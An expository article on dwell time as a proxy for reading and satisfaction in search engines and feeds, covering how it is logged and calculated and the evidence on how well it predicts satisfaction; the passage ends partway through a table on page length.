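# Dwell time as a measure of reading and satisfaction, and what happens when systems are trained on it

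## What dwell time is and why systems record it

Dwell time is how long a person stays on an item, such as a web page, post or video, from when it opens or appears on their screen until they leave it. Companies that run search engines and recommenders (systems that pick items for people who have not typed a query) use dwell time instead of asking people whether they got what they wanted. Older papers call it "reading time" or "display time".

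When someone clicks a search result, the search engine logs the query, the page's address and the time of the click. It also logs the time of the person's next click or query, and dwell time is the difference between the two times. Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) give two examples in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*. In the first, someone searched for "what to serve for dinner along with chicken parm", clicked a result and then returned to the results, with a dwell time of 19 seconds. They labelled that click satisfied. In the second, a search for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" led to a 55-second visit to a page with difficult text, which they labelled dissatisfied.

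Relevance is how well a document meets the need behind a query. Satisfaction is a person's judgement that an item or a session gave them what they wanted. An article on aneurysms can be relevant, accurate and complete but can still leave a reader unsatisfied if they cannot follow it.

Neither searcher reported whether they were satisfied, so the labels are estimates. Kim and colleagues estimated satisfaction in two ways. For one set of clicks, assessors looked at the page, the query, and the queries just before and after it, then rated the searcher's likely satisfaction on a five-point scale. For a much larger set, the researchers counted the searcher as dissatisfied with a click whenever they went on to reword the query.

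If the cook had told the search engine whether the page helped, that would have been explicit feedback, a judgement that a person gives on purpose. The 19 seconds are implicit feedback, behaviour that a system records in passing and that somebody later interprets as a sign of preference. Dwell time is a proxy for satisfaction, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Web search engines usually count a click as satisfied if the visit lasts 30 seconds or more, a cut-off that misclassifies both of these searches.

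### Why people's ratings are not enough

People rarely rate what they read, even when rating takes almost no effort. *GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) described a public trial of a recommender for Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Over seven weeks from February 1996, 250 volunteers entered 47,569 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating took at most one extra keystroke, yet in the busy groups users rated as few as 1 to 2% of the articles. Much of this was unavoidable because nobody could read everything. A person who spends ten seconds on each article gets through 360 in an hour, and Usenet carried 50,000 to 180,000 new messages a day. But the volunteers also left many articles unrated after reading them, and informal feedback suggested that they preferred not to think about what the right rating would be.

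The gap mattered because GroupLens predicted each reader's rating from the ratings of people with similar taste. When two readers had rated few articles in common, the system had little basis for comparing them. An article that nobody had rated got no prediction.

Current platforms also get little explicit feedback. *KuaiLive-M3* (2026), a live-streaming dataset, contains 35.8 million records of people playing streams and 25,403 questionnaire answers, or about one answer for every 1,400 plays. Complaints are rare too. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that, among about 7,600 users of a video recommender, 60% reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw, and more than 95% reported at most one in 100. Reporting took several steps, and many users may have skipped videos they disliked instead of reporting them.

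*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as sparse but high-quality data, because they reflect satisfaction directly, and treats clicks, viewing and skips as plentiful data to align with them. The experiments in *KuaiLive-M3* partly support the view that the answers are valuable. Several ranking models improved when the researchers added the questionnaire answers to the play records, so the answers carried information that the play records lacked. One method that relied heavily on the answers failed to beat the others, which the researchers attributed to the shortage of answers.

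Effort is one reason for the shortage. Oard and Kim observed in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* that users of working systems seldom use the buttons for marking a document relevant, probably because each judgement takes time and thought. Some interests are also hard to put into words. Sakagami and Kamba, in *Learning Personal Preferences on Online Newspaper Articles from User Behaviors*, gave the example of earthquake news, which people want badly just after an earthquake and less as time passes. Readers will find it a chore to keep a list of keywords up to date, and may not know what belongs on it.

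Kelly and Belkin (2001) saw gathering evidence of relevance passively as attractive because it takes no extra effort from the user. Nearly every visit produces some evidence, including visits by people who never answer a survey. Oard and Kim thought the quantity of implicit feedback might eventually make it more useful than explicit feedback, even though it reflects the user's opinion only indirectly. They also raised the question of consent, since people need to understand what a system does with observations of them.

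Inferring interest from behaviour is less precise than asking readers to rate articles. Sakagami and Kamba compared the two on a personalised online newspaper, with about thirty articles a day for six days. Five readers scored every article by hand. For five others, the system added 10 points to an article's score when the reader scrolled through it and 10 when the reader enlarged it, and subtracted 10 if the reader did neither. A third group had the same rules with bonuses of 30 points. Hand scoring produced the most accurate newspaper. The 10-point rule worked from the first day but stayed less accurate, and the 30-point rule did not work at all, because it made readers look interested in far too many topics. Groups of five are too small to show how large the difference is in general, but the results do show that a designer must decide how much each behaviour counts towards a preference,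 and can decide badly, which is also true when the behaviour is time spent reading.

Explicit feedback is also incomplete. Kim, Teevan and Craswell (2016), in *Explicit In Situ User Feedback for Web Search Results*, asked users of a large search engine for a thumbs up or thumbs down when they pressed the back button to return to the results. The dwell time that best separated the two answers was 87 seconds, compared with the customary 30. But the question never reached searchers who found what they wanted and closed the browser without going back.

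### Timing the readers of Usenet

Researchers began timing readers in order to filter Usenet. In the early 1990s, users had to tell a filter what they wanted, often through keywords with if-then rules. Morita and Shinoda (1994) objected in *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval* that this gave more work to people who already had too much to read. They proposed observing users' behaviour instead, above all how long they spent reading.

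Oard and Kim describe an earlier system, InfoScope, a Usenet filter that Stevens presented in 1993. It recorded whether a user read or ignored a message, saved or deleted it, and posted a reply. Stevens found this evidence useful for following long-term interests because the system could collect it constantly without disturbing anyone. InfoScope also predicted how long a user would spend on a new article from the time spent on similar ones, then built queries to fetch articles with long predicted times. The design assumed that the longer a person looks at an article, the more desirable it is, with no upper limit.

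GroupLens tested the idea with volunteers reading at their own desks. In initial studies, Konstan and colleagues found that reading time predicted preferences nearly as well as explicit ratings and provided far more data. They concluded that implicit ratings such as reading time were critical to getting people to use the system, because most users would want predictions but might not want to do any work for them.

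### What a click leaves out

Systems already record clicks, which are also implicit and free to collect. But a person clicks before seeing the page, based on a title, a picture or a line of summary, so the click is evidence about the preview rather than the page. Kim and colleagues list further distortions in search: people click results because they are near the top, and an attractive caption draws clicks to a poor page.

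Facebook had this problem in its News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the site. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that urges people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such posts drew many clicks, so the ranking showed them to more people and placed them higher. But when Facebook surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

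To correct for this, Facebook began timing how long people spent away from the site after clicking a link. If they stayed away for a while, it assumed they had found something valuable, and if they came straight back, it assumed they had not. It also began comparing a link's clicks with its likes and comments, reasoning that an article many people open but few discuss has probably disappointed them. Both corrections rely on what people do after they have seen the article.

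### From timestamps to a training target

Between the log and an improved search engine or feed lies a chain of steps:

timestamps → time on the page → reading → satisfaction → training target

A log records when events happen, so an analyst calculates dwell time by subtracting the time of the click from the time of a later event. The result depends on which event the analyst uses. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a click on a result for the query "Garfield". The searcher's next action at the search engine came 145 seconds after the click, but the browser left the page after only 40 seconds. If the searcher never returns to the engine, its log has no later event, and dwell time can't be calculated from it.

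An open page also doesn't prove that anyone is reading it, since the person may have answered the telephone. Sakagami and Kamba complained that Morita and Shinoda had told their subjects to do nothing but read, which ruled out fetching coffee or looking at new e-mail, as ordinary visitors do.

Even if the person did read for the whole 55 seconds, they may have been absorbed or struggling with the vocabulary. Someone who wanted a side dish may have found one in the first paragraph and left satisfied. Inferring satisfaction from reading therefore requires knowing something about the page and why the person visited it.

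Unlike the earlier steps, which were inferences, turning satisfaction into a training target is a decision. Someone chooses a number, and a learning program adjusts the system to raise it. For instance, an engineer can use the 30-second rule to label millions of past clicks as satisfied or dissatisfied without asking any searchers, then train a ranking program on those labels. Any errors in the earlier steps carry over into the training.

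### Prediction and optimisation

Dwell time may predict satisfaction in logs from a period when nobody was trying to increase it. Whether it still predicts satisfaction after someone has trained a system to raise it is a similar question, but it needs different evidence.

The question about untouched logs is one of conditional probability. Write T for dwell time, and let S equal 1 if the person was satisfied and 0 if not. Dwell time predicts satisfaction if P(S = 1 | T = t) changes with t, and the 30-second rule supposes that it rises. By Bayes' rule,

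P(S = 1 | T = t) = p(t | S = 1) · P(S = 1) / p(t),

where p(t | S = 1) is the share of satisfied visits that last about t seconds and p(t) is the share of all visits that do. The share of satisfied visits in the log, P(S = 1), has a large effect. Assessors working for Kim and colleagues judged 82.8% of clicks satisfied. Imagine a visit length that is twice as common among dissatisfied clicks as among satisfied ones. In a log with that share, a visit of this length still has a 71% chance of being a satisfied one. In the balanced sample that the researchers drew for their tests, half satisfied and half dissatisfied, the chance is 33%. The same number of seconds can thus be good news in one collection of clicks and bad news in another, and what a collection contains depends on what the search engine chose to show.

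Training a search engine on dwell time changes what it shows. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses items, and training for dwell time means looking for the policy with the highest average dwell time, T. Average satisfaction, S, may or may not rise with it. A log gathered under the old policy is not enough to tell, even if T and S are strongly correlated in it, because the new policy will show other items, or the same items in different proportions. Pages that people value and pages that confuse them both produce long visits, and training on dwell time alone rewards both.

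Facebook had already had this problem with clicks. Its ranking rewarded them, so it spread the headlines that were best at attracting clicks. Once the ranking also counted the time people spent away from Facebook after clicking a link, publishers had a reason to lengthen visits by whatever means worked.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) notes that developers typically optimise recommenders for watch time, likes, shares and similar interactions. The company showed randomised surveys in its video feeds, asking people how well a video matched their interests, and compared the answers with the rules it had been using to guess those interests. The rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when they identified a video as a match, the viewer agreed slightly less than half the time. But if training on watch time and likes had already shaped the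 feed where people were surveyed, the figure cannot show whether the rules were poor guides from the start or became so under training. To find out, a company would have to train the system on a different target for some users and not others, then survey both groups.

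## How dwell time is calculated from access timestamps

When a browser requests a page, the server logs the page and the time the request arrived. It logs nothing when the reader finishes, so dwell time calculated from such a log has to be measured from that request to a later one.

Piccardi, Gerlach and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-Scale Characterization of How Readers Browse Wikipedia*, analysed 6.52 billion page loads from four weeks of the English edition's server logs. Each entry recorded the page title, the time, the type of device, the web address the reader came from and a pseudonymous identifier. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports a median gap of 74 seconds between two consecutive page loads by the same reader, or 63 on mobile devices and 93 on desktops. This differs from the time a typical reader spends on an article, because readers often left Wikipedia between the two loads,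 usually for a search engine, and the gap includes their time away. The median also excludes any article after which the reader loaded no other page, and Piccardi and colleagues found that most reading sessions consisted of a single page load. *Dwelling on Wikipedia* (TeBlunthuis, Bayer and Vasileva, 2020) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began measuring time on each page view in 2017.

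### Three durations for one click

Search engines have the same difficulty, because they cannot observe what people do on other companies' pages. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of timing a click on a search result:

- Server-side dwell time runs from the click to the next query or click that the search engine can record.
- Client-side dwell time runs from the click until the browser closes or leaves the page. Measuring it takes software on the user's own computer, such as a browser toolbar.
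- Trail dwell time is the client-side time on the clicked page plus the client-side time on every page the user reached from it by following links.

Suppose a user clicks a result and does everything that follows in the same tab:

| Time | What the user does | In the search engine's log? | Seconds to next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | Clicks a result, which opens page A | Yes | 40 |
| 10:00:45 | Follows a link from page A to page B | No | 60 |
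| 10:01:45 | Opens webmail from a bookmark | No | 180 |
| 10:04:45 | Returns to the results and clicks another one | Yes | |

Client-side time is 40 seconds, the time on page A. Trail time is 40 + 60 = 100 seconds, and it stops at the webmail because no link led there. Server-side time is 40 + 60 + 180 = 280 seconds. The search engine has only the first and last rows, so it cannot distinguish this user from someone who read page A for nearly five minutes. If the user had closed the browser after checking the mail, the last row would be missing and server-side time could not be calculated, but the browser would still have the client-side and trail times.

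Client-side records have their own errors. The clock starts at the click, so if page A took 5 seconds to load, the user had at most 35 seconds to read it. If the user had opened the webmail in a new tab, leaving page B loaded behind it, and then gone back to the results from page B's tab, trail time would have been 280 seconds instead of 100. Client-side time also includes any time the user spends away from the screen.

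### Testing the measures against satisfaction

To find out which duration best predicts satisfaction, Kim and colleagues drew 7,500 queries and their clicks from the logs of US users who had installed the Bing search toolbar and agreed to share their data. They kept only clicks for which they could calculate all three times. For each click, two outside assessors who saw no timing information judged whether it had satisfied the searcher, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then discarded satisfied clicks at random until there were as many satisfied as unsatisfied clicks, which left 1,602 of each.

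They then trained a program, called a classifier, to tell satisfied clicks from dissatisfied ones. It learned from nine tenths of the clicks and sorted the remaining tenth, and they repeated this until it had sorted every click. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | Mean for satisfied clicks | Mean for dissatisfied clicks | Accuracy using this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-side | 71.5 s | 67.9 s | 50.9% |
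| Server-side | 264.8 s | 178.6 s | 56.8% |
| Trail | 287.0 s | 154.8 s | 60.1% |

With all three measures, accuracy rose to 67.2%. (The paper's captions and its text number the tables differently, so anyone checking these figures should go by what each table contains.)

Client-side time, the most exact measure of time on the clicked page, was barely better than guessing at telling satisfied clicks from dissatisfied ones. The two groups' means differed by only 3.6 seconds, while their standard deviations were 169 and 188 seconds. In the worked example, if page B held the answer, the click on page A served the user well, but its client-side time would still be 40 seconds, the same as for someone who gave up on page A and went back. Trail time and server-side time both include page B. Server-side time also includes the irrelevant webmail, but the researchers think it did better than client-side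 time because it is closer to the length of the whole trail.

They also argue that client-side time is good at detecting dissatisfied clicks, since the classifier that used it identified 76.6% of them, more than with either of the other measures. But this is weak evidence, because the same classifier also labelled 74.8% of the satisfied clicks as dissatisfied. It applied that label to about three quarters of clicks regardless of how the assessors had judged them.

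Client-side time was more useful when combined with trail time. Together they gave 65.3% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for trail time alone. With both, a classifier can distinguish a user who spent 100 seconds on page A from one who passed through it on the way to something else. Features of the query, such as its length and how rare its words were, gave 63.4% accuracy alone and 75.2% when combined with all three time measures.

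For satisfied clicks, mean trail time was longer than mean server-side time. When someone browses in a single tab, trail time can't be the longer of the two, because the whole trail falls between the click and the return to the search engine. The most likely explanation is that some people left pages open in other tabs after they had gone back to searching.

Kim and colleagues recommend trail time where it is available and server-side time otherwise, because few people install a toolbar and a search engine can calculate server-side time without one. Their results apply only to searchers who came back, since the sample excluded visits with no server-side time. They left the last click of a session to future work.

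### Filling in a missing end

An analyst who wants to keep such visits has to estimate when they ended. The simplest method is to assume that each visit ended a fixed time after the last page load. *Reconstructing Detailed Browsing Activities* (2021) did better with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model estimated how long a person had spent on each site from the sites in their browser history and the timing of the visits. Its estimates accounted for 92% of the variation in the true times (R² = 0.92). That figure is for whole sites, where an overestimate on one page can offset an underestimate on another, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for a single article.

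Recording software in the browser can also miss the end of a session. In *Analysing Parallel and Passive Web Browsing Behavior*, von der Weth and Hauswirth (2014) used a browser add-on that sent each event to a server and discarded it if the connection failed. When someone shut down the computer without closing the browser, the add-on could not report that the session had ended, so the researchers used the last recorded event as the end. If that event was a page load, the final page's dwell time was calculated as zero.

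### Pages in other tabs

Tabs complicate both server-side and client-side timing. While the user is in another tab, client-side time keeps running for the page they left. Huang and White, in *Parallel Browsing Behavior on the Web*, studied about 60 billion page views that a browser plug-in recorded in June 2009 from more than 50 million consenting users. After 88.7% of page views, the user's next page view was in the same tab. But when the researchers grouped page views by tab, the user had switched to another tab and come back at least once in 57.4% of these tab sessions. Both can be true because people commonly viewed five to ten pages in a tab, and a single switch was enough to count.

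Some people open several search results in new tabs before reading any of them. Among users who made at least 100 searches in the month, 36% did this at least occasionally. In *No Search Result Left Behind*, Huang, Lin and White found a similar share, two-fifths of users, on a large commercial search engine. This habit badly distorts server-side times. If someone opens five results at two-second intervals, the search engine calculates a dwell time of two seconds for each of the first four, even if the person then reads them all for several minutes. The 30-second rule would mark those four clicks as unsatisfying.

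Von der Weth and Hauswirth used an add-on that detected whether a page was in the selected tab. They analysed its 30 most active users, whom they assumed to be mostly academics. More than 6% of the pages these people loaded were never visible, mainly, the researchers think, because people opened results in background tabs, found what they needed in the first one or two and closed the rest. Facebook's pages were visible for 54.5% of the time they were loaded, but Google's for only 19.7%, since people left lists of results open while looking at the results themselves. Of the five sites compared, Google had the most loaded time but the smallest share of it in view. The sample is small and more than a decade old, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

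### Idle time and cut-offs

A page can use the Page Visibility API to detect whether it is in the selected tab. The API notifies the page's scripts when the user switches tabs or minimises the window. Iqbal, Scott and Cleveland, in *Measuring Actual Visitor Engagement in News Websites*, preferred it to the older "focus" and "blur" events, which gave many false alarms. For example, opening a small window on top of the browser fires a blur event even though the page is still in view.

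To exclude time when the user is away, their script also listens for key presses, clicks, scrolling and mouse movement. A counter goes up by one every second until no input has arrived for a set period, for example 30 seconds. With that setting, the script counts 30 seconds both for someone who studies a diagram for two minutes without touching the mouse and for someone who leaves the room straight after the last click. A shorter limit would count less of the time after someone leaves, but it would also cut off more of the reading.

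von der Weth and Hauswirth compared two ways of detecting idleness. One used the browser's own activity check and counted a user as idle after a minute without input. The other looked for gaps between logged events, with cut-offs of 60, 240 and 960 seconds. The methods often disagreed. Scrolling through a long article generated no new log entries, so it could look like idleness in the log while the browser registered it as activity. Moving the mouse across a browser window counted as activity too, even if the user was working in another program. Idle time also depended on the hour, with the lowest shares during working hours.

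Correcting for idleness can remove real use, because an input-based rule counts users as absent whenever they aren't typing, clicking or scrolling. In the same study, users were active for 50.0% of the time that LinkedIn pages were visible but only 32.8% of the time for YouTube. The researchers presume that many people sat back and watched a video, or played music and left the computer.

Even measures with the same name can differ. Von der Weth and Hauswirth calculate an "active ratio" by dividing active time by visible time. Iqbal and colleagues also report an "active ratio", but their script divides active time by all the time since the page loaded. If a page is loaded for 100 seconds, visible for 50 and in active use for 25, its active ratio is 50% by the first calculation and 25% by the second.

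Some systems limit the credit for each gap instead of waiting for signs of idleness. Iyamu (2026), in *Activity Frames*, describes a program that turns a record of someone's screen into a diary of their activity. If Δt is the gap between one snapshot of the screen and the next, the program credits

min(Δt, 90 seconds) if Δt is at most 300 seconds, and nothing if it is longer.

A gap of 40 seconds counts in full, 180 seconds counts as 90, and 400 seconds counts as zero. But the recorder took a snapshot about every 30 seconds even when the user did nothing, so few gaps were long enough for the cap to matter. On one professional's computer, 45% of the credited time was in intervals that ended without any input, and unbroken runs of these intervals lasted up to 42 minutes. The user spent some of that time reading or watching and some away from the desk. Two of the user's monitors were active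 at once in 27% of the recorded minutes, so the program's totals for each application counted those minutes twice.

Cut-offs for grouping page loads into sessions are much longer than those for measuring dwell time. Piccardi and colleagues treated two Wikipedia page loads as consecutive if less than an hour separated them. That is reasonable for deciding whether the loads belong to the same sitting, but an analyst who used the gaps as dwell times would record 50 minutes for an article that someone left open while at lunch.

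### Timing posts in a feed

People see posts in a feed without opening them, so there may be no click or page exit to mark when viewing starts and ends. Apps instead record viewport time, which is how long a given part of the feed is visible on the screen. LinkedIn's 2020 definition, which Social Media Today quoted, includes time "on the feed", which starts when at least half of a post is visible, and time "after the click", which is spent on whatever the member opens from the post.

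*COFFEE* (Roychowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta logs views of posts for its advertising models. The system records a view if at least half of the post is visible for at least 250 milliseconds. It stores how long the post stayed visible as the dwell time, along with the post's position in the feed and a timestamp. For videos, 30% of the picture has to be visible for at least one frame, and the dwell time is the total viewing time. A view lasting a fifth of a second can therefore be recorded for a video but not for a text post. Because the shortest views of text posts are missing, their average dwell time looks longer relative to that of videos.

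Post size also affects how a visibility rule measures dwell time. If two short posts are both more than half visible for the same ten seconds, the log records twenty seconds of dwell time. If a post is more than twice the height of the screen, a literal half-visible rule would never record any dwell time for it.

An app may reduce dwell time in seconds to a yes or no. LinkedIn's feed ranking predicts "long dwell". Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) define this in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* as staying on a post longer than a threshold that depends on the type of post. They also found that dwell times within a session are similar. If a member spent more than 15 seconds on the first post, later posts in that session were more likely to be viewed for more than 15 seconds than posts in other sessions. A long dwell time may therefore reflect how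 much time the member had that day as well as the post's content.

Combining logs from different parts of a system adds another source of error. *DynamiX* (2025) matched the time people spent looking at ads with later conversions, the purchases or other actions that advertisers want. Logging discrepancies meant that the timestamp for seeing an ad could differ from that of its associated conversion, so the researchers compared periods of time instead of single events. They found that people spent longer on ads, on average, in the five minutes before a conversion. Timestamp errors of a few seconds matter little in a five-minute window, but the window also includes every other ad the person saw.

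## Does time on a page mean that it was read?

A browser may correctly record that a page was in view for 60 seconds, but that dwell time is the same whether the person read and understood the text, skimmed it, looked only at a photograph, or was in another room. An idle timer can detect some of the absences.

Reading speed narrows the possibilities, because it limits how much text anyone can have read in those 60 seconds.

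### How many words fit into a visit

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined the results of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading silently in English averaged 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Most people read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. Skimming can be three or four times as fast as a person's normal reading, according to research cited in *Identifying Modes of User Engagement with Online News* (Grinberg, 2018).

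At r words a minute, a page of W words takes 60 × W / r seconds. For a page of 600 words, that gives:

| Speed | Time for the whole page | Words covered in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 175 words a minute (slow reader) | 206 s | 88 |
| 238 words a minute (average reader) | 151 s | 119 |
| 300 words a minute (fast reader) | 120 s | 150 |
| 952 words a minute (skimming at four times the average) | 38 s | 476 |

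The average reader can read only a fifth of this page in 30 seconds, the customary cut-off, and even the skimmer would not reach the end. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have several reading "gears", apart from reading a text versus scanning it. So if a visit is far too short for reading the whole page, the person probably skipped most of the words.

They may still have found what they wanted. The cook who spent 19 seconds on a page about side dishes had time to read about 75 words at average speed, enough to find a suggestion. The person who spent 55 seconds on the page about aneurysms had time for about 218, and probably fewer because the text was hard.

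Most real visits are much shorter than 30 seconds. For *Off the Beaten Tracks*, Weinreich, Obendorf and colleagues logged 137,272 page visits by 25 volunteers in 2004 and 2005. The median visit lasted 9.4 seconds, and a quarter lasted less than 4 seconds. Leaving out repeat visits raised the median only to 12.4 seconds. New pages that people left in less than 12 seconds had 430 words on average. Reading 430 words takes 108 seconds at average speed, and 12 seconds is enough for about 48 words.

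Many of these pages required little reading. More than 15% of page requests went to Google's search sites, where people were mostly choosing a link. But 11.6% of visits to new pages lasted more than two minutes, and about a fifth of those lasted between 30 minutes and five days. The researchers think people had left most of these windows open in the background.

Nielsen (2008), in *How Little Do Users Read?*, used the same volunteers' data to estimate that people have time to read at most 28% of the words on a page during an average visit, and that 20% is more likely. Nielsen calculated the 28% limit from visit times and word counts because the logging software could not detect what anyone was looking at. The volunteers were experienced web users, and only nine of the 25 had backgrounds outside computer science, so other people may have read more slowly or stayed longer. Browsing has also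 changed in the twenty years since.

### When people leave

A person who leaves after five seconds has probably decided the page is not worth reading. Liu, White and Dumais (2010), in *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time*, looked for signs of this decision in how long people stayed on pages. They used an engineering method for studying how long machine parts last, and treated leaving a page like the failure of a part.

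Their data came from two weeks of logs from US users of a browser plug-in who had agreed to share their browsing. The researchers kept 205,873 pages, each with at least 10,000 recorded visits. For each page, they fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the density of visits of length t is

f(t) = (k/λ) · (t/λ)^(k−1) · exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale, λ, is in seconds and stretches or compresses the curve. The shape, k, determines whether people become more or less likely to leave as time passes. To see this, divide the density by exp(−(t/λ)^k), the share of visitors who are still on the page after t seconds. The result is the hazard, or the rate at which the remaining visitors are leaving at that moment:

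h(t) = (k/λ) · (t/λ)^(k−1).

If k is 1, the rate is the same throughout the visit. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as the failure rate does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so the longer someone has stayed, the less likely they are to leave in the next second.

Liu and colleagues found that k was below 1 on 98.5% of the pages. They also fitted the Weibull distribution and a simpler one, which assumes a constant leaving rate, to four fifths of each page's visits. When they tested both on the remaining visits, the Weibull distribution fitted better on about 86% of pages.

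The scale λ, the time by which 63% of visitors have left, was at most 70 seconds on 80% of pages. The mean visit is λ · Γ(1 + 1/k), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For a page with λ = 70 seconds and k = 0.65, the median visit is 40 seconds, but a few very long visits raise the mean to 96 seconds.

A new visitor to that page has a 25% chance of leaving within ten seconds. After a minute, the chance of leaving in the next ten seconds is 9%, and after two minutes it is 7%. If visitors left at a constant rate and the mean visit were still 96 seconds, the chance would be 10% in every ten-second period.

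Liu and colleagues call this pattern "screen-and-glean". People first skim a page to judge whether it is worth their time, and many leave at this stage. Those who stay look through it for what they need. The median k ranged from 0.65 for pages about education to 0.80 for pages about vehicles, so the leaving rate fell more steeply on the education pages. The researchers suggest that people are harsher when they screen pages that are less entertaining.

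But the leaving rate can also fall when nobody is screening. If half of a page's visitors arrived by mistake and leave at a steady 10% per second, while the other half leave at a steady 1%, the overall rate starts at 5.5%. After 30 seconds, nearly all the visitors who came by mistake have gone, and the overall rate is 1.6%. The rate fell because the mix of visitors changed, even though no individual became less likely to leave. Liu and colleagues proposed separating visits by how people reached the page, for example from a search or an advertisement, which would help to test this explanation.

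A low leaving rate late in a visit does not show that the remaining visitors are reading, because someone who has walked away with the page open is also unlikely to leave it in the next second. The logs behind this analysis recorded when people moved between pages, not where they were looking.

### Checking time against eyes and cursors

*Segment-level display time as implicit feedback* (Buscher, van Elst and Dengel, 2009) compared two ways of finding out which parts of a document had interested a person. One used an eye tracker, which can show where someone is looking, and the other used the time each part was on the screen. The 32 participants viewed documents in front of an eye tracker, then used a search engine and rated the relevance of the results.

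Display time gave a much coarser picture than eye tracking, as one would expect when several paragraphs fit on a screen and a person can look at only one at a time. But it worked as well as eye tracking for reordering search results and adding terms to a query, and both did better than a method that ignored the person's behaviour. Improving a search may require only a rough idea of which passages interested someone, so display time could help even if it doesn't show which sentences the person read.

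Eye trackers are impractical for millions of users, so researchers have looked for substitutes, such as the mouse cursor on desktop computers. *No Clicks, No Problem* reports an eye-tracking study in which cursor position was closely related to where people were looking, especially on search results pages. In *Beyond dwell time*, Guo and Agichtein (2012) used cursor movement and scrolling to tell whether someone was viewing a relevant document. Their model estimated relevance better than dwell time alone, so people who spend the same time on a page can behave differently in ways that reveal how useful it is. But because the model estimated only relevance, its success does not establish that cursor movement can separate reading from skimming.

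Phones have no cursor, but their screens show only a small part of a page at once, which makes viewport time more informative. *Towards better measurement of attention and satisfaction in mobile search* recorded both people's gaze and the visible part of the page as they searched on phones. In *Modeling Sub-Document Attention Using Viewport Time*, Grusky, Jahani and colleagues (2017) used viewport time to estimate how much attention people gave to each part of a news article. They checked their model against known reading rates, using 1.2 million reading sessions. Such a check can reveal impossible results, such as a paragraph apparently read at 2,000 words a minute, but it can't detect when someone stares at the paragraph while thinking about something else.

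Viewport time is harder to interpret when several items are visible. In *Fragmented Visual Attention in Web Browsing* (2023), 18 participants browsed news feeds in one or several columns while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Their attention was fragmented, and depended on how many items were on the screen and what they were. A post can therefore accumulate viewport time even when the person hardly looks at it.

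### The longest visits to news articles

Grinberg looked for signs of reading in 7.7 million views of 66,821 articles from seven news publishers, which the analytics company Chartbeat collected in October 2014. Each record showed how long the page was visible, how far down the person scrolled, and how many seconds they spent scrolling, typing, touching the screen or moving the mouse. These three measurements take much less storage than a continuous record of the visit.

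The same dwell time can mean different things depending on an article's length. Grinberg told Nieman Lab (2018) that spending a lot of time on a short article is a good sign, but spending the same time on a long one is less good. He therefore added measures that accounted for length, including the proportion of the article that had appeared on screen and the average scrolling speed.

He first set aside visits in which the page was visible for less than ten seconds or there was no activity. He then fitted a statistical model that sorted the remaining visits into five groups by how similar their measurements were, and named each group after the behaviour it suggested.

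| Group | Mean time visible | Mean active time | Mean depth reached, as a share of article length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 24 s | 13 s | 106% |
| Read | 87 s | 30 s | 110% |
| Read (long) | 226 s | 79 s | 168% |
| Idle | 398 s | 15 s | 94% |
| Shallow | 647 s | 8 s | 37% |

(Depth can exceed 100% because people scroll past the end of the article, for example to the comments.)

Up to a point, longer visits involved more reading. But the two groups with the longest visits had little activity, and people in the "shallow" group saw only about a third of the article, though it was on their screens for more than ten minutes on average. This group made up less than 2% of page views, but a system that treated every extra second as more reading would rank these visits above all the others.

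To check the labels, Grinberg estimated how fast each person would have had to read the part of the article they scrolled through. In the "scan" group, the middle half of visits implied speeds of 1,035 to 1,823 words a minute, too fast for reading or even ordinary skimming. In the two "read" groups, the middle half implied 200 to 600. Most adults read at no more than 300, so some of these people must have been skipping parts of the text. Three quarters of "idle" visits implied less than 100 words a minute, which suggests that people were active briefly and then inactive for a long time.

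Some of the idle visitors may still have been using the page. Idle visits were relatively common on a site that published instructions for making and repairing things, and Grinberg thinks people may have left the screen to follow them.

Grinberg matched his two reading groups to the "deep" and "complete" visits that Lagun and Lalmas had identified in 2016 from a full record of each visit to a news page. This agreement makes it more likely that the groups are real patterns of behaviour, but neither it nor the speeds prove that anyone was reading. Grinberg says that stronger evidence requires a controlled setting, where researchers can use eye tracking or test people's comprehension.

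Grinberg also tested how well an article's average dwell time predicted what its visitors had done. When he used only the length of the text and the amount of other material on the page, the correlation between the predicted and actual share of "read" visits was 0.33. Adding average dwell time raised it to 0.40, while adding scrolling depth and activity raised it to 0.58. For "idle" visits, adding average dwell time raised the correlation more, from 0.37 to 0.58. So a high average was a better sign that many people had left the article idle than that many had read it at ordinary length. Scrolling and activity did better partly because Grinberg had used the same measurements to define the groups.

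### Page length and short visits

If everyone read articles to the end, visits to longer articles would last longer. Seki and Yoshida (2019), in *Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application*, tested this with a week of data from July 2017 from Gunosy, a Japanese smartphone news app. They used the median dwell time for each page, so that a few people who left the app open would not distort the result, and included only the most viewed tenth of pages in each category.

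| Category | Correlation between page length and dwell time |
|---|---|
| Politics | 0.602 |
| Sports | 0.561 |
| International | 0.527 |
| Society | 0.454 |
| Economy | 0.432 |
| Column | 0.367 |
| Entertainment | 0.309 |
| Technology | 0.245 |
| All pages together | 0.291 |

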